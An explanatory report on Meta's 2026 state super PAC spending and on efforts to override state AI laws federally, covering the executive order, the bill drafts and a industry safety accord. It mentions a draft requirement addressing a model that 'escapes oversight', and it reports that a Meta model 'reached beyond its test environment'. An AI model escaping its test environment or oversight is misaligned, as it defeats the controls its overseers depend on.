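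Meta gave the national committee three aims: defending American technology companies, advocating for AI progress, and "putting parents in charge" of what their children do online. On its political engagement page, Meta asks for laws that would make app stores verify users' ages and get parents' approval for downloads, which would put much of the burden on Apple and Google. A legislator could therefore win Meta's support for reasons unrelated to AI, so the whole sum can't be counted as spending against state AI laws.

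Meta had put $65 million into the two committees by early 2026, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Two offshoots appeared, Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats in Illinois and Forge the Future Project for Republicans in Texas. The progressive news site Common Dreams says they were meant for congressional races, but that is probably a mistake, since both Meta and AllSides describe the program as support for state candidates.

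The committees backed candidates from both parties in the primaries, especially in states considering AI laws or moratoriums on data centers, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. The California committee spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the state's Democratic nominee for governor and the largest reported beneficiary.

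Meta later got some of the money back through two refunds from the national committee in July and August 2026 and one from the California committee in August.

| Committee | Meta put in | Refunded to Meta | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
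| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

Meta left the committees with $40 million, which may be more than they spent. That is about one and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The national committee returned nearly half of its money and the California committee returned only 15 percent, so Meta cut its funding much less in its home state than elsewhere.

A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to say more. One possible reason is that many legislative seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides them and there is less to influence by August. Another is that the public had turned against AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that two other groups of AI super PACs sharply reduced their spending after the primaries as anger over data centers grew. Those groups had other donors and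 worked on congressional races, so this is at best indirect evidence about Meta.

Meta does not run the super PAC Leading the Future, but the group is easily confused with Meta's own committees because it also wants a national AI law that overrides state ones. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in November. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

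Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the state candidates Meta supported. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece in *In These Times*, argues that technology companies and their executives largely lost, but it treats the industry's spending as a whole. Even a full list of Meta's winners and losers would be hard to interpret, because a committee that backs favorites in both parties will win most of its races whether or not its money made a difference. How those legislators vote on AI bills from 2027 will be a better test of the spending's effect.

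## Meta and the search for a national AI law since the vote

While Meta was funding state campaigns, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress kept looking for another way to override state AI laws. By December 2026 they had tried funding threats, lawsuits, the annual defense bill and several drafts of a national law, but none had produced a statute.

In August 2025, seven weeks after the Senate vote, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named Meta, OpenAI and Google among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. Meta's own statements on particular proposals are hard to find, and reports rarely quote the company, so its position on most of them has to be inferred.

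| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Federal duties it would add | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None, but it steers federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules | – | None | Administration policy |
| Cruz framework and bill, September 2025 | None in the bill, though the framework favored limits on states | – | None, and it would waive some existing ones | Not enacted |
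| Defense bill, November 2025 | Never settled | Never settled | Never settled | Dropped |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | – | None directly | No court ruling yet |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" standard | No limit reported | Mainly child protection, with no new regulator | Advice to Congress |
| Online-safety trade, June 2026 | State AI regulation | 3 years | Child safety, voice and likeness, age verification | Not enacted |
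| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Risk plans and audits for large developers | Partly reissued as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | 3 years | Audits and transparency reports | Pending, with a rewrite under way |

### Three attempts in 2025

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) came out in July, three weeks after the vote. It recommended keeping AI-related federal funds away from states with burdensome AI rules, while respecting their right to pass "prudent laws", but did not clearly distinguish the two. Cruz had tried to apply the same kind of pressure through broadband grants, but the plan had no statute behind it. Meta probably cared more about the plan's support for open-weight models, the main subject of the company's March filing.

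In September, Cruz published a framework for AI legislation that favored limits on state rules. The SANDBOX Act, which he introduced with it, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hindered an AI product, renewable for up to ten years in total. But the bill did not limit state laws, so a waiver would not have helped a developer facing New York's RAISE Act.

House Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the defense bill that Congress passes every year and members find awkward to oppose. Trump publicly urged them on in November. The Byrd Rule did not apply, but the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The leaders gave up in early December without settling on a public text. Meta's lobbying totals don't show what it wanted from the defense bill.

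### What an executive order can do

On December 11, 2025, days after that attempt failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials and cannot by itself preempt state law. Congress can preempt state law, and agencies sometimes can if Congress has given them the power. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He was right, but the order works by means other than preempting state laws directly.

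One approach is litigation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. To win, the government must show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Because there is no general federal AI statute, its arguments are mostly constitutional, such as that a law compels speech or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. The Supreme Court made the commerce argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

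The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its broadband networks. Such a condition needs some basis in the law that created the grants, and a state that sued could point out that the Senate rejected a similar condition in 2025. But a governor who needs the money may leave an AI bill unsigned rather than sue.

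A third route to preemption is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The theory is that a state law that makes developers alter accurate outputs, for example to reduce bias, forces them to deceive customers. In July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would only announce the agency's view, which a court could reject.

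The order has had some effect without a ruling. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. The report seems to overlook Colorado. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had both sued over the state's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it in May before any court ruled. The new version relies on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. The suits may have hurried the change, but Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original act from the time he signed it in 2024.

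Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The bills were often narrower than before, covering subjects such as chatbots that talk to children. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of large models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies.

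The order's design is very close to Meta's March 2025 request, because both use the president's policy as the standard for judging state laws.

### Two offers from the White House

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page legislative framework. Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) reports that the administration wanted the framework to supersede existing state laws and hoped to turn it into a bill within months. The framework covered subjects including child protection and the energy costs of data centers, and it proposed no new regulator. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". It offered the states more than the 2025 moratorium had, but very little to replace a law like the RAISE Act.

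The administration made a more concrete offer in June. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that it was negotiating with senators to block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for three online-safety measures. These were the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms responsible for protecting minors from certain harms; the NO FAKES Act, on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness; and federal age verification. Marsha Blackburn was leading work on the text, which was consistent with the terms she had set for preemption in 2025. Free-speech groups objected to the package, and it had not become law by December.

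The bargain would have been awkward for Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, which run no large social network, would have gained the pause on state laws and given up little in return, while Meta would have had to accept new duties for Instagram and Facebook. Age verification rules might have made the package more acceptable to Meta if Congress had placed the burden on app stores, as Meta wants. It is unclear whether Meta supported the package, though a company that cared only about AI rules would have had good reason to.

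### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the moratorium, returned to his original idea of pairing preemption with federal rules. On June 4 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

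Tennessee's law on voice imitation and rules on hiring software mostly concern use, so they would probably survive, but a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data would not. Trahan's office also listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which it said the bill would "federalize". State attorneys general could enforce the federal versions, but state legislatures could not add to them.

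In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover safety incidents, the security of unpublished model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that large developers would face audits twice a year.

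Tech Times names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies facing audits. Meta's revenue is far above the threshold, so the duties would almost certainly apply to it too if its models count as frontier models. The rule on unpublished weights would apply to Muse Wonder but would have little effect on the models whose weights Meta publishes.

Few people liked the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. In July, the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

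The new bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, protections for minors, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it refers to laws passed after the bill, California's and New York's existing rules would survive, and developers would still face several sets of rules. If it refers to any obligation beyond the federal ones, the bill would override the two states' rules.

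On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed changing the bill again so that stronger state laws would stand. She has more leverage than she had in June because Democrats are set to control both chambers in January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto a version that left the strictest state laws in place.

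### Zuckerberg's accord

There is little sign that Meta wanted federal duties before the autumn of 2026. In June the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for federal review under a voluntary program. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the company the lone holdout among major American developers. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that an agreement may have been close, and Meta may have objected to the terms rather than to review itself. Still, Meta is unlikely to have been lobbying for a compulsory program while it was slow to join a voluntary one.

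On September 29, Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord also seems to have been his idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the conversation was with House Speaker Mike Johnson and that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but Politico confirmed the story with five people. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

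The accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal monitoring of what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports

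None of the main press accounts of the accord mentions a provision on state law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and could not override state law anyway, so the signers must still obey California's and New York's laws. Companies could cite it to argue that state audit laws are unnecessary, but that argument is weak while the accord has no penalties or timetable.

The accord marks a change in Meta's position. Eighteen months after the company asked for preemption with no federal rules attached, its chief executive was promoting outside audits, which both the Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act would require. He told reporters that "this is a start". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and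 regulations".

That line doesn't commit Meta to supporting any bill. Meta also had reasons to offer something in September. It had recently disclosed that one of its models reached beyond its test environment, and leaders of several other companies were calling for a slowdown, a position Zuckerberg distanced Meta from. The evidence suggests that Meta will accept audits when companies run the system themselves. Signing the accord doesn't show whether Meta would accept the same audits with fines of $1 million a day.

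### One standard or a federal minimum

Most participants in the debate now accept some federal law but disagree about whether states may go beyond it. A single standard would be a ceiling that states could not exceed, while a federal minimum would be a floor that overrides only weaker state laws. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. A federal ceiling of 15 days would override New York's deadline, but a floor of 15 days would leave it in place, and a company operating in both states would probably report everything within 72 hours.

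Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that includes Meta, made the industry's case at a Washington conference on December 1, 2026. He said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wants one consistent standard, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He warned that differing rules burden small businesses most and that some services might leave states where compliance is too hard.

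The small-business argument is a good case against differing state rules for ordinary users of AI, such as employers that use hiring software. It hardly applies to the safety duties in the June draft, which would cover only developers earning more than $500 million a year. The leading House bill would therefore provide uniform rules mostly for companies that could afford to comply with differing state laws, and would leave the rules that small firms face to the states.

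Schruers also gave an example of conflicting requirements, which advocates of the 2025 moratorium had struggled to do. Some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, but laws also limit the personal information that companies may collect or keep to do so. A company can comply with a limit on keeping data by deleting the record after checking a user's age, but a limit on collecting data is a more serious problem. However, these laws are about children online, and the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave such laws alone.

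Butler, speaking for EPIC, agreed that Congress should lead. He wanted it to find the strongest protections that states have passed and match them in federal law, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts in the usual way. If Congress did match the strongest state law, companies would at first face much the same requirements whether or not federal law let states go further. The difference would appear later, when a new risk emerged and a state wanted to act before Congress did.

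That was the main worry of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the bill's preemption period. He would have Congress regulate catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. His own Utah bill, which would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, deals at least partly with the risks he would leave to Congress. His position makes sense if states are to act on catastrophic risk only until Congress does. He withdrew the Utah bill in 2026 after the White House called it unfixable, and plans to bring it back.

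*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the National Governors Association took a similar view in November. The association wants the federal government to regulate national risks and states to protect consumers, workers and children. This division resembles the one in the Obernolte-Trahan bill, and it would address the strongest part of the industry's complaint, since no developer can easily train a different frontier model for each state.

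Supporters of a federal floor have yet to resolve how to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. Reporting deadlines are easy to rank, but it is much harder to say whether a public report protects people better than a confidential audit. Audits also lack an agreed standard. Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures, perhaps with help from the International Organization for Standardization, and Fiefia worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Both problems also apply to Zuckerberg's accord.
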